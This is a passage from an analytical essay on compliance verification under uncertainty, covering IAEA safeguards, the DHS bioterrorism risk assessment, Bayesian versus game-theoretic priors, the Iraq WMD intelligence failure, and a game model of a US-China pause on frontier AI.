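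But if the state's loss from detection were only 1 instead of 3, the inspector would need a detection probability of about 55%, and alpha at the less accurate plant would have to rise to 19%. Unless the inspector knows how much the state wants the plutonium and how much it fears getting caught, her choice of alpha and the detection goal will be arbitrary. Because the IAEA uses fixed goals, it does not have to answer those questions publicly about a member state that sits on its board.

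### The same standard for every state?

From the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, the IAEA developed its Safeguards Criteria, which set how often and how intensively inspectors checked a plant, based on its type and the kind and amount of material there. The IAEA assumed that any state might have the means to turn diverted material into a weapon, whatever else inspectors knew about that state. This treated states alike, but it concentrated inspections on countries with large declared nuclear industries and did little to help inspectors find undeclared plants.

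After inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear material and activities in several states in the early 1990s, the IAEA began to look at each state as a whole. It named this approach the "State-level concept" in its report for 2004. It now designs a separate inspection plan for each state that takes into account six factors, including the state's nuclear industry and technical abilities, its safeguards agreement, how well it cooperates and inspectors' experience there. According to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, the IAEA had finished updating 53 existing plans by 2016.

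The main argument for the concept is that it wastes less effort. Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015), in *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept*, describe it as an attempt to direct safeguards to the areas of greatest proliferation risk. In the store of 200 cans, inspectors who accepted a 20% chance of detection instead of 90% could measure 77 fewer cans and spend the time looking for a secret plant elsewhere.

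Many governments were suspicious, and their objections peaked in response to the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), a report that member states had requested. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer who supports the concept, says it met with a "decidedly vitriolic response". The Carnegie Endowment (2014), a think tank, reported that governments wanted to know which states the approach would cover and whether the agency could vet all the data it needed. Russia asked whether information from third parties, which can include the intelligence services of rival states, would make safeguards biased and subjective. The agency responded in 2014 with a supplementary document explaining that the concept gave it no new rights and states no new obligations.

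In 2026 Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations still described State-level approaches as "merely an experiment" pending a full report to the IAEA's board, and called for respect for the presumption of innocence.

Russia's objection has some substance, although Russia has its own reasons to resist closer scrutiny of its partners. If inspectors look harder at one state because of a rival's tip, they are acting on something like a prior, and the state can't examine its source. More searching also tends to turn up more anomalies, which may seem to confirm the original suspicion. The IAEA replies that the six factors are objective and that it does not judge a state's intentions when it analyses how the state might obtain weapons material. The claim of objectivity is easier to accept for a list of reactors than for an assessment of how well a government has cooperated.

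The old criteria also involved such judgements. Requiring the same detection probability everywhere makes sense if all states are equally tempted and equally able to build a weapon, and few of the governments that objected can have believed that.

### Replacing suspicion with incentives

Several researchers have tried to give the state-level approach a basis that does not depend on anyone's opinion of a state. They start from what the IAEA calls acquisition paths. One example in the IAEA's glossary is to divert declared spent fuel, secretly extract the plutonium at a declared plant and turn it into metal at an undeclared site. In *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (2016), each path is a possible strategy for the state in a game against the inspectorate, and the value of a set of inspections is the inspectorate's expected payoff at equilibrium. *Acquisition Path Analysis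 Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016) applies the same combination of path-finding and game theory to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

In an invented example, a state can follow a fast path, worth 1 to it if it succeeds, or a slow one, worth 0.6. Detection costs it 1 on either path, and compliance is worth 0. Tsebelis's formula for the patrol rate, temptation / (temptation + loss), also gives the detection probability at which a path stops being attractive, which is 50% for the fast path and 37.5% for the slow one. Inspectors who watched only the fast path would drive the state to the slow one. If the state has no plant to extract plutonium and would need years to build one, both paths are worth less and require fewer inspections. Inspectors can therefore allocate their effort according to what the state could do, without estimating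 the probability that it will cheat.

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (2016) does this in more detail for a single uranium enrichment plant. A simulation estimates the detection probability for each combination of an inspection plan and a way of cheating, and weights that probability by the amount and quality of the material obtained. The program then repeatedly adjusts the two sides' strategies to each other until neither side can do better.

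*Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) uses a game with many players to divide inspections among states in a way that deters violations. It starts from the Non-Proliferation Treaty's original emphasis on objectivity. With a formal model, a state can see which assumption brings it more inspections and dispute that assumption.

Yet someone has to estimate how much each state would value a bomb. If success on the fast path were worth 3 to a state with a hostile neighbour, the required detection probability would rise from 50% to 75%, and that state would get more inspections than a safer country with identical reactors. Its government could reasonably complain that the inspectors had still judged it. That complaint would be weaker than under a prior, because a state with a strong motive to cheat may still be certain to comply if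 the inspections are good enough. The IAEA could also assign the same motives to every state and vary only their technical abilities. That would be easier to defend, but it would give the most tempted states too few inspections or the others too many.

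## United States bioterrorism assessments: subjective probabilities for an adversary

Acquisition-path models require an estimate of how much a state would value a bomb. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had a harder job in 2006, when it set out to rank the germs and toxins that terrorists might release, because it did not know who the attackers would be or what they wanted. Its analysts asked experts how likely an attacker was to make each choice leading to an attack, rather than modelling the attackers' motives.

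A 2004 presidential directive called for such an assessment every two years. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the first one in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and concluded that nobody should base decisions on it until DHS had corrected its faults. The reviewers thought the main fault was how it treated the attacker's choices.

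### An event tree with an attacker in it

DHS took its method from nuclear power, where engineers use event trees to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. An event tree divides an accident into steps, such as a pump failing and then its backup failing. Each step has a probability that may depend on the steps before it, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence.

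The DHS tree had 17 stages. The attacker's choices included one of eight kinds of target, one of 28 biological agents, and how to produce, transport and spread the agent. At five stages the authorities had a chance to stop or detect the attack. Experts, most of them from the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, supplied a probability for every outcome and a range around it. According to the National Research Council, the tree for a single agent needed at least 5,448 probabilities. A computer drew 500 versions of each tree from the experts' ranges and combined them with estimates of the number of deaths. A typical path might have a probability of one in ten billion and lead to tens of thousands of deaths.

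An engineer can estimate a pump's failure rate without looking at the consequences of failure, because the consequences don't affect how often the pump fails. The DHS analysts treated the attacker's choices in the same way. If scientists had discovered that one of the 28 agents was far deadlier than previously thought, the estimated deaths would have changed, but the probability that a terrorist would pick that agent would have stayed the same. The reviewers wrote that for decisions this complex, the probability of an adversary's action "should be an output of analysis, not an input."

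Suppose an attack with agent A would kill 1,000 people, one with agent B would kill 600, and experts think there is a 70% probability that an attacker would choose A. The expected toll of an attack is 880. A vaccine would cut the deaths from A to 200. If the attacker's probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 320, so the vaccine seems to save 560 lives per attack. But if attackers hear about the vaccine and switch to B, the toll is 600 and the vaccine saves only 280.

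The reviewers proposed three replacements. The first was a decision tree in which the attacker picks whatever best serves his aims. The second had three levels, in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and responds, and the defender then uses them to limit the damage. The third was a game with random consequences. The reviewers said their approach did not require predicting what terrorists would do and would give a conservative estimate of risk. In the example, an attacker who always does the most damage kills 1,000 people before the vaccine and 600 after it. This gives a conservative estimate of an attack's toll, but the estimated benefit of the vaccine, 400 lives, is still too high if attackers actually chose A only 70% of the time.

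The reviewers also showed that replacing each expert's range of probabilities with its average would leave the overall distribution of deaths unchanged. If an expert thinks the probability of some outcome is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the calculation gives the same result as if she had said 20%. An inspector who cannot defend a particular prior therefore gains little by replacing it with a weighted range of priors. The spread matters only if the inspector can learn more before acting or faces the same opponent repeatedly.

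The reviewers also found a mistake in the formula for repeated attacks. If each further attack has a 90% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks, counting the first, is 10. The original formula gave 1.25 and a later correction gave 91. The reviewers thought DHS should drop this part of the assessment anyway, because both sides would change their behaviour after a first attack and the experts' probabilities would all be out of date.

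### The department's defence

DHS saw a draft in January 2008 and objected strongly. In a technical review, DHS (2008) denied ignoring the attackers' intelligence. The analysts who supplied the probabilities had discussed what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions, and had allowed for this in their numbers. One of the reviewers, Stephen Pollock, had agreed in a meeting that this was possible.

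DHS also criticized the proposed replacements. It argued that an attacker who always picks the most damaging option must know which option that is, but even the US government, after years of modelling, could not always predict the effects of a biological attack. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists expect, which DHS did not have. A simpler analysis that scored the biological agents on several criteria had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking.

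The last point is weak, since two rankings can agree while both leave out how attackers would respond to a new defence. The point about perceived consequences is much better. Terrorists who choose anthrax because they have heard of it, or because one of them once worked with it, will not switch to another agent just because that agent kills more people in a government simulation.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) continued the defence in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, arguing that every probability is conditional on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns terrorism, storms or machinery. They were not neutral, since Steven Bennett had managed the assessment, and Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt had polled experts for the department's reply.

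This seems right as a statement about probability, since an expert can say how likely an attack with agent A would be with a vaccine and without one. But she then has to give a separate set of answers for each defence the government is considering, and thousands of probabilities were already a lot to ask for. The attacker may also know things that she does not. If he has a strain that the vaccine does not stop, he may choose agent A for that reason, while she thinks the vaccine has made it unattractive. The government could then direct money away from defending against the attack he is planning, even if her probabilities were reasonable given what she knew.

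DHS changed less than the reviewers wanted. It acknowledged one mistake, which it had already corrected and which it said had not affected the results. The reviewers had asked for absolute risks instead of a relative scale, because relative figures would stay the same even if deaths from every agent fell by two-thirds. DHS kept a relative scale for its 2008 assessment, but used an improved version that Pollock had helped to develop. It budgeted for work on decision models of terrorism from the 2009 financial year, and publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later assessments.

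### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Theorists had argued about the same problem in the journal *Management Science* in 1982. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey argued that a player should form probabilities for what the others will do and choose the act with the highest expected payoff. As Levi (1998) restates their argument in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, the rules of Bayesian rationality do not determine how to arrive at those probabilities. A player should use whatever evidence she has about whether her opponent is rational and whether he thinks she is, since these are questions of fact. Rational players who do this need not end up in an equilibrium.

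The Leipzig theft experiments show how strong this position can be. While the penalty was low, about 60% of inspectees stole, so an inspection earned an average of 1 point. After the penalty went up, about 40% stole, so an inspection lost an average of 1 point. An inspector who predicted theft from the record would have inspected in every round of the first half and in none of the second, and would have earned more than by inspecting at the equilibrium rates. She did not have to worry about opponents reacting to her choices, because the computer matched her with new anonymous opponents each round.

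A subjective probability of violation can depend on what the inspector announces, so this position does not require Tsebelis's fallacy of treating an opponent like the weather. If she announces nothing and the state cannot see her choice, the probability should not change when she changes her mind.

John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that game theory describes how to act rationally when all the players expect each other to be rational. Someone who knows that the players are like this but ignores the theory's conclusions about them discards information. He thought the theory could help players form sensible expectations even when they are less than fully rational.

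His case is most convincing when the opponent can work out what the inspector believes. In the arms inspection example, an alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by 16, and the inspector acts on it if she then thinks the chance of a violation is above 10%. If her prior is 5%, an alarm raises it to 46%, so she will act on every alarm. A state that knows this will not violate, so her 5% was too high. If her prior is 0.1%, an alarm raises it to only 1.6%, so she will ignore every alarm, and a state that knows this will certainly violate. The only prior consistent with the state's response to it is the equilibrium one, 0.69%.

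But this argument holds only if the players are rational and the state also knows the inspector's prior. If the state does not know it, the inspector can consistently assign any probability to a violation. The state might violate because it expects her to ignore alarms. She might ignore them because she expects it to comply. It might comply because it expects her to act on them, and she might act on them because she expects it to violate. Each choice is a best response to a belief about a rational opponent. So Kadane and Larkey are right, in this game, that rationality alone does not determine the prior. Sugden (1991) finds a similar puzzle at the centre of game theory, where a player must treat her opponent's acts like states of nature while recognising that the opponent is as rational as she is.

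Harsanyi's information is more useful when the state can see the inspector's rule before it decides, because the inspector does not have to guess what the state expects her to do and can rule out any violation that would leave the state worse off. A year after the exchange, *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* suggested another compromise, using models that combine rational analysis with other influences on behaviour.

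### Adversarial risk analysis

In 2009 David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed adversarial risk analysis. The defender forms a subjective probability for what the opponent will do, as Kadane and Larkey recommend, but she derives it from the opponent's decision problem, assuming that he pursues his interests.

The defender first lists the opponent's options. She usually does not know what each option would be worth to him, so she gives each value a probability distribution. For one possible defence, she draws a set of values at random from these distributions and works out what an opponent with those values would do. She repeats this for many draws, and the share in which he attacks is her probability of an attack under that defence. She does the same for her other defences and picks the one with the best expected result for her.

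For an invented treaty, no simulation is necessary. A state loses 3 if the inspector detects a violation. If she does not, it gains an amount g, which she thinks is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. There are no false alarms, and compliance is worth 0. If the detection probability is D, the state violates when its expected gain exceeds its expected loss:

(1 − D) × g > D × 3, or g > 3D / (1 − D)

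At 50% detection, the state violates if its gain is above 3. Seven tenths of the possible gains are above 3, so the violation probability is 70%. At 70% detection, the gain has to be above 7, and the violation probability is 30%. At 80%, the gain would have to be above 12, which the inspector considers impossible, so the state complies.

The inspector's choice between these rates depends on her own losses. Suppose she loses 2.7 by inspecting, and an inspection always uncovers a violation if there is one, so the detection probability equals the probability that she inspects. As in the arms inspection example, she loses 12 from a violation she misses and 3 from one she catches.

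| Detection probability | Gain needed for a violation | Violation probability | Inspector's expected loss, including inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | above 0 | 100% | 12.00 |
| 50% | above 3 | 70% | 6.60 |
| 70% | above 7 | 30% | 3.60 |
| 75% | above 9 | 10% | 2.55 |
| 80% | above 12 | 0% | 2.16 |

The best rate is just under 77%, where even a gain of 10 is not worth the risk. Her expected loss is then about 2.08, all of it from the cost of inspections.

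An analyst who treats the violation probability as fixed could greatly increase the loss. Suppose she observes many such treaties under 75% detection and correctly finds that 10% of states violate. An inspection costs 2.7 and saves 9 when there is a violation, so at a 10% violation rate it saves only 0.9 on average. She recommends ending the inspections, expecting the loss to fall from 2.55 to 1.20. But without inspections every state violates, and the loss rises to 12.

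Weissenberger's test-ban model also made the violation probability depend on the inspector's threshold, but it assumed only three types of treaty partner. With a continuous range of gains from violation, the modeler doesn't have to decide in advance which states can be deterred. For example, a state with a gain of 8 violates when the detection probability is 70% and complies when it is 75%.

The method still needs a subjective input, and the answer can be very sensitive to it. If the state's gain could be anything up to 20, the violation probability at 80% detection would be 40% instead of zero. An inspector who cannot defend a prior for violations may find a distribution for gains just as hard to defend. But she has more evidence about gains, since she can ask what the state would do with the forbidden item and what it has given up for similar advantages in the past. If she is willing to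 inspect often enough, she only has to defend the upper limit of the range, because the shape of the distribution below it doesn't matter.

The zero in the table also depends on the state making no mistakes. Many of the Leipzig inspectees stole even when they could expect to lose by it. If the inspector thinks there is a 5% chance that a government will violate against its own interests, she should replace the zero with 5%. That figure would again be a subjective probability like those DHS collected.

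### What the opponent believes

In the treaty example, the state knows the detection probability. If it didn't, its decision would depend on what it thought the probability was. A state that believes detection is 50% likely will violate with a probability of 70%, even if the inspector has secretly raised the rate to 80%. If the inspector thinks the state is equally likely to believe 50% or 80%, her probability that it will violate is 35%. DHS made the same point when it said that a model of terrorists must use the consequences they expect, not the true ones.

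Beliefs are harder to model when the inspector has announced nothing and the state tries to work out what she will do. The state has to consider what she expects it to do, and she has to consider what it thinks she expects. The inspector might start by assuming that the state expects a 50% chance of detection and violates with a probability of 70%. Against that state, an inspection saves an average of 6.3 and costs 2.7, so she should inspect every time. If the state foresees this, it complies. If the inspector foresees that the state will comply, she never inspects, and if the state foresees that she won't inspect, it violates whatever its gain. The violation probability goes from 70% to 0 to 100%, and then keeps alternating between 0 and 100% as the reasoning continues.

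Analysts who use level-k models stop such a chain of reasoning after a fixed number of steps, and here that number completely determines the answer. The inspector could assign a probability to each stopping point and average the answers, but those probabilities would be as hard to defend as the prior she was trying to avoid.

Harsanyi would look for the equilibrium, the point at which further reasoning changes nothing. In this game, the inspector then inspects 70% of the time and the state violates with a probability of 30%. The expected saving from an inspection is 0.3 × 9, or 2.7, which equals its cost. If the state's gain could be anything up to 20, the inspector would inspect about 82% of the time, but the equilibrium violation probability would still be 30% because it depends only on the inspector's costs. An inspector who trusts the equilibrium therefore doesn't need a distribution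 for the state's gain to calculate the violation probability, but she has to assume that both sides have reasoned their way to the equilibrium.

If the inspector can commit to an inspection rate and show the state that she keeps to it, neither side has to guess what the other expects. Her expected loss also falls, from 3.60 in the equilibrium to about 2.08. Making such a commitment visible is easier for treaty inspectors than for DHS. Terrorists can read about a new vaccine in the newspapers, but they cannot easily tell how closely the police are watching suppliers of laboratory equipment, and the police would not want to tell them.

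## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: a strong prior and ambiguous evidence

American intelligence agencies knew much more about Iraq in 2002 than the DHS experts later knew about future terrorists. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, hidden a nuclear programme and obstructed UN inspectors for years. In a National Intelligence Estimate that October, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons and probably between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agents. Most also thought it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it.

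The United States invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and reported in 2004 that it had found no stocks of biological weapons, no substantial stocks of chemical weapons and no attempt to restart nuclear weapons work after 1991. The president appointed the WMD Commission to explain the error, and its *Case Study* of 2005 traces how the intelligence agencies reached each judgement. The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed, but wrong about almost everything else.

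The agencies had high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence in the nuclear forecast. They also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of these programmes, and they admitted lacking specific information on many key aspects. A reader could not tell from these labels how much of the confidence came from recent reports and how much from Iraq's past.

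### The aluminium tubes

As late as December 2000, the agencies thought Iraq had taken no major steps towards restarting its nuclear programme. In March 2001 they learned that it was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. An Army intelligence centre with expertise in conventional weapons thought they were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for 81-millimetre rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA agreed with the Department of Energy.

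The CIA told senior officials about the disagreement but added that all the agencies agreed the tubes could be used in centrifuges. That shows only that a nuclear programme might have wanted such tubes. To form a likelihood ratio, the analysts also had to estimate how probable the purchase was without a nuclear programme. In 1996, Iraq had declared to inspectors rockets that used tubes of the same dimensions and material.

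A hypothetical example shows how much the prior mattered. Suppose a CIA analyst thinks the tube purchase is five times as likely with a nuclear programme as without one, and a Department of Energy analyst thinks it is half as likely. If both start at 50%, they end at 83% and 33%. If both start at 90%, they end at 98% and 82%, so they disagree about whether the tubes are evidence of a programme, but both still think Iraq probably has one. In the real dispute, the Department of Energy similarly rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, citing attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq wanted African uranium. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence inadequate.

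The Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets. The CIA had doubted this partly because Iraq demanded more precise tubes than a rocket seemed to need. Iraqi engineers told the Survey Group that their rockets were inaccurate, their superior wanted quick results and they feared blame, so they tightened the specifications without working out what was wrong. This does not fully explain why, just before the war, Iraq was accepting lower-quality home-made tubes for the same rockets while still trying to import the precise ones. An analyst who assumed that a rocket programme would order only what it needed would underestimate how often an innocent buyer asks for more precision than necessary.

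### Counting one suspicion several times

The WMD Commission considers it reasonable, given Saddam's record, that analysts began with the hypothesis that he still had weapons. It criticizes them for letting that hypothesis turn into a presumption, so that they required proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and some began to disregard evidence against their view.

In Bayesian terms, Iraq's history of deception belonged in the prior, but the analysts counted it again when they interpreted new evidence. Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA called this a probable "cover story". A guilty state and an innocent one would both have said it, so the statement alone should hardly have changed anyone's estimate. The tubes also matched rockets that Iraq had declared five years before the purchase. This was evidence of innocence, but the analysts used the cover-story theory to dismiss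 it.

Some analysts made a worse mistake and treated contradictory information as a sign that Iraq was still hiding its weapons. Suppose the agencies had a 20% chance of finding clear proof of a programme if there was one, and no chance if there wasn't. Finding no proof would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and would lower a prior of 90% to 88%. Better concealment would bring the ratio closer to 1, but never above it. A long record of deception is therefore a reason to give an empty search little weight, but not to count it as evidence of weapons.

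The agencies also counted some evidence more than once. Nearly everything they knew about Iraq's supposed mobile germ factories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The president's daily intelligence briefings repeatedly covered the same topics, which gave an impression of confirmation even when the reports shared a source. A report with a likelihood ratio of 3 should multiply the odds by 3 however often it is repeated, but a reader who mistakes five versions of it for independent reports will multiply them by 243.

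### Why Iraq could not easily prove its innocence

The agencies inferred from gaps in Iraq's accounts to the UN that it had kept up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles. One would expect such gaps if a state had kept weapons, but a state that has secretly destroyed weapons, or lost or falsified its records, will have gaps too.

Iraq had given inspectors strong reasons to doubt its accounts. After the 1991 war Hussein Kamil, who ran its military industries, had nuclear documents and equipment moved around the country to keep them from inspectors. Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme that summer, after the IAEA confronted it with evidence, but held back much of the rest until Kamil defected in 1995. According to the Survey Group, the programme had ended in 1991. For four years Iraq was therefore hiding a programme that no longer existed, and inspectors could not easily tell this from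 hiding an active one. American analysts had underestimated the programme before the war, and in 2002 they worried about repeating the mistake.

Better spies might not have helped much. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy chemical and biological stocks. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) write in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* that many people in Iraq's ruling circle believed the weapons existed. An honest informant could therefore have given the Americans a false report.

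Saddam also seems to have wanted some doubt to remain. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites an account by Woods, Lacey and Williamson of a meeting at which he told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons. When someone suggested publicly removing all doubt, he refused because he thought it would encourage his enemies to attack. Jelnov and colleagues, who rely on secondary sources, identify these enemies as Iran and Israel. They add that he expected to survive any war with the Americans, so he may have thought that admitting weakness was the greater danger.

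If that is right, his refusal to cooperate fully was weaker evidence than it looked. Suppose 90% of states with secret weapons would refuse full inspections. If only 10% of unarmed states would refuse, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 9. If fear of a neighbour leads 60% of unarmed states to refuse, the ratio is 1.5. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a similar state, which faces one adversary inclined to attack if it is weak and another inclined to attack if it is growing strong. Under some conditions, its best strategy is to leave both uncertain about its strength.

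### Models in which both sides choose

Game theorists have drawn on Iraq in several models of secret arming and preventive attack. They disagree about the effects of better intelligence because they make different assumptions about why the stronger country attacks.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models a state deciding whether to make a military investment that would shift the balance of power, and a rival deciding whether to attack first. If the rival can see the investment, its threat of war deters the state from investing, and there is peace. If the investment might go undetected, the state may be tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence. The probability of arming therefore depends on the chance of detection and on how readily the rival would fight on suspicion. For example, a rival that would lose five times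 as much from the weapon as from a war should attack once it thinks the chance of a weapon is above 20%. In this model, better intelligence makes peace more likely, and perfect intelligence guarantees it.

According to Jelnov and colleagues, Debs and Monteiro attribute the invasion to two problems: Iraq could not commit to staying unarmed, and the United States could not establish that Iraq wasn't arming. Inspections that found nothing in 2003 would have solved only the second problem.

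In Jelnov and colleagues' model, the state can open its facilities to prove that it has no bomb, but some states would rather be attacked than do so. The potential attacker does not know which kind of state it faces. Its intelligence system reports "bomb" or "no bomb" and is right with a known probability. In their numerical example, the attacker loses 0.8 from a mistaken attack and gains 0.7 from a justified one, so it should attack when the chance of a bomb is above 53%. The state values an undetected bomb at 1 and peace without a bomb at 0.15. They use an accuracy of 80%, and the other rows come from their formulas.

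| Accuracy of intelligence | Chance that a state refusing inspection is building a bomb | Chance of attack on a refusing state with no bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 84% |
| 80% | 82% | 50% |
| 90% | 11% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% |

The sudden change comes at an accuracy of about 86% (the article prints 82%, which does not follow from its formula). Below 86%, attacking after every report of a bomb would not deter a state that wants one so badly. The attacker must also strike sometimes when its intelligence reports no bomb, which is worthwhile only if bombs are common. As the intelligence improves, a report of "no bomb" becomes more reliable, so bombs must be even more common for a strike to be worthwhile despite it. O'Neill's paradox, in which a better test led to more cheating, has the same cause. Above 86%, attacking only after reports of a bomb is enough to deter most building. The chance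 that such a report is true then stays at 53% however good the intelligence becomes, like the constant posterior in the arms inspection game.

When its intelligence is 80% accurate, the attacker strikes 37.5% of the time after a correct report that there is no bomb. As in Avenhaus's game, the attacker's payoffs and the accuracy of its intelligence determine how often the state builds a bomb. Better intelligence also affects what a refusal means. At 80% accuracy, a state that doesn't much mind inspections opens its facilities to avoid a mistaken attack, but at 90% the risk of such an attack is so low that even this state refuses inspections.

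Baliga and Sjöström reverse the attacker's motive. In their model, some leaders of a big power always attack a small state, some never do, and the rest attack only if they think it is unarmed. The small state can try to build weapons and can refuse inspections, which are always accurate in the model.

Suppose the small state loses 6 by running a weapons programme, which has an even chance of success, and loses 50 from an attack if it is unarmed or 10 if it is armed. If inspections reveal everything, and the big power attacks an unarmed state half the time and an armed one never, the programme reduces the state's expected loss from attack by 12.5, which is more than 6, so the state always runs it. If the state refuses inspections, the big power is equally likely to attack whether or not the state is armed. Weapons then help only by reducing the harm from an attack, and the programme is worthwhile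 only if the chance of attack is at least 30%. In equilibrium, the state runs the programme just often enough to keep the chance of attack at that level. With suitable payoffs for the big power, the state runs it half the time instead of always.

So in this case perfect information causes more arming, but only if weapons are fairly cheap for the small state. If they are expensive enough, the small state stays unarmed under full disclosure, and the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. There is also a "crazy" type of small state that builds weapons whatever happens.

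The models of Debs and Monteiro and of Jelnov and colleagues better fit the threat Iraq faced from the United States, and Baliga and Sjöström's fits the threat from Iran. An inspector who knew that Saddam was behaving strategically would still have needed to know which enemy he feared more to predict whether more openness would make him more or less likely to arm.

### Whether history can supply the prior

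An analyst who distrusts both intuition and game theory could estimate the probability of a violation from past cases. The IAEA's Board of Governors has found six states in non-compliance with their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. About 190 states have such agreements, so the rate is about 3% per state, or roughly one in a thousand per state per year since the first of these findings in 1991. The chance that a state is violating now is different from both figures, because it also depends on how long violations last. If each lasted ten years, about 1% of states would have been violating at any one time.

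These figures also omit states that were never caught. If the IAEA and its helpers detect half of all violators, the true rate per state is 6%, but nobody knows what share they detect. Inspectors missed a violation by Romania's communist government, which its successor later reported. Iraq's nuclear programme was far larger than any intelligence service had realised before the 1991 war.

Even a complete count would describe only how states behaved under the inspections and penalties of the time. A rate of 3% could mean that few governments want a bomb, or that many do but the risk of detection deters them. An official who concluded from the low rate that inspections were unnecessary would repeat the mistake of the analyst in the invented treaty example, who recommended ending inspections because only 10% of states violated.

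The prior also depends on whether one counts states or agreements. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a report from an American think tank, argue that arms control agreements which nobody ever violated are "rare indeed". This is compatible with a 3% rate among states, because an agreement with 190 members counts as violated if one of them violates it. They draw on four cases of violation and concede that the sample may be skewed. They think governments are more likely to violate an agreement if they are authoritarian or accepted it under duress. Both were true of Iraq, so an analyst who looked only at similar states would have started with a high prior, as the agencies did. An analyst estimating the chance of a secret AI project would have even less history to draw on.

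A high prior for violation would have been right about Iraq in some respects. Koch and colleagues count it among their violators, and its missiles exceeded the UN's limit. But a state can break its disclosure obligations without having weapons of mass destruction, and the United States went to war over those weapons.

The outcome alone doesn't prove that the agencies' prior was unreasonable, since someone who is right to be 90% sure will still be wrong one time in ten. The WMD Commission's record of how analysts handled the tubes, the denials and Curveball is stronger evidence, because that work would have been poor even if the weapons had turned up. Iraq shows how people with a confident prior can explain away the evidence that should correct it.

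The Iraq case does not show that equilibrium reasoning would have done better. All three models date from after the invasion, when it was known that there were no weapons to find. Even with hindsight, the answer depends heavily on the inputs. Using the payoffs in Jelnov and colleagues' example, an analyst in 2002 who thought American intelligence was 80% accurate would have put the chance of an Iraqi bomb programme at 95% after a refusal and a report of a bomb. If she had thought it was 90% accurate, she would have put the chance at 53%.

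## A proposed pause on frontier AI: the detection rate that removes the incentive to cheat

Past violations of AI treaties cannot supply a prior, because as of late November 2026 the United States and China had announced no agreement limiting the training of AI models. There were only proposals and talks. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction." According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

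The US-China talks are much less ambitious. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments would hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state agency Sputnik, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They were also setting up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*,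 thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

### Four outcomes

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks when two rival countries would both sign a pause and keep to it. In his model, the country that leads in AI proposes a level of monitoring. If the other country (the follower) refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. The table gives one country's payoff, excluding the cost of monitoring.

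| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| Country advances | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

This section uses Gan's notation, so C is now the payoff from cooperation and no longer the loss from a wrong challenge. T is the payoff from a breakout, a secret advance that the rival does not answer in time. R is the payoff from a race, and S is the payoff from waiting while the rival pulls ahead.

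Gan calculates these numbers from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Sole control of the technology adds 4, and an equal share adds 2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Developing the technology reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, and a breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2.

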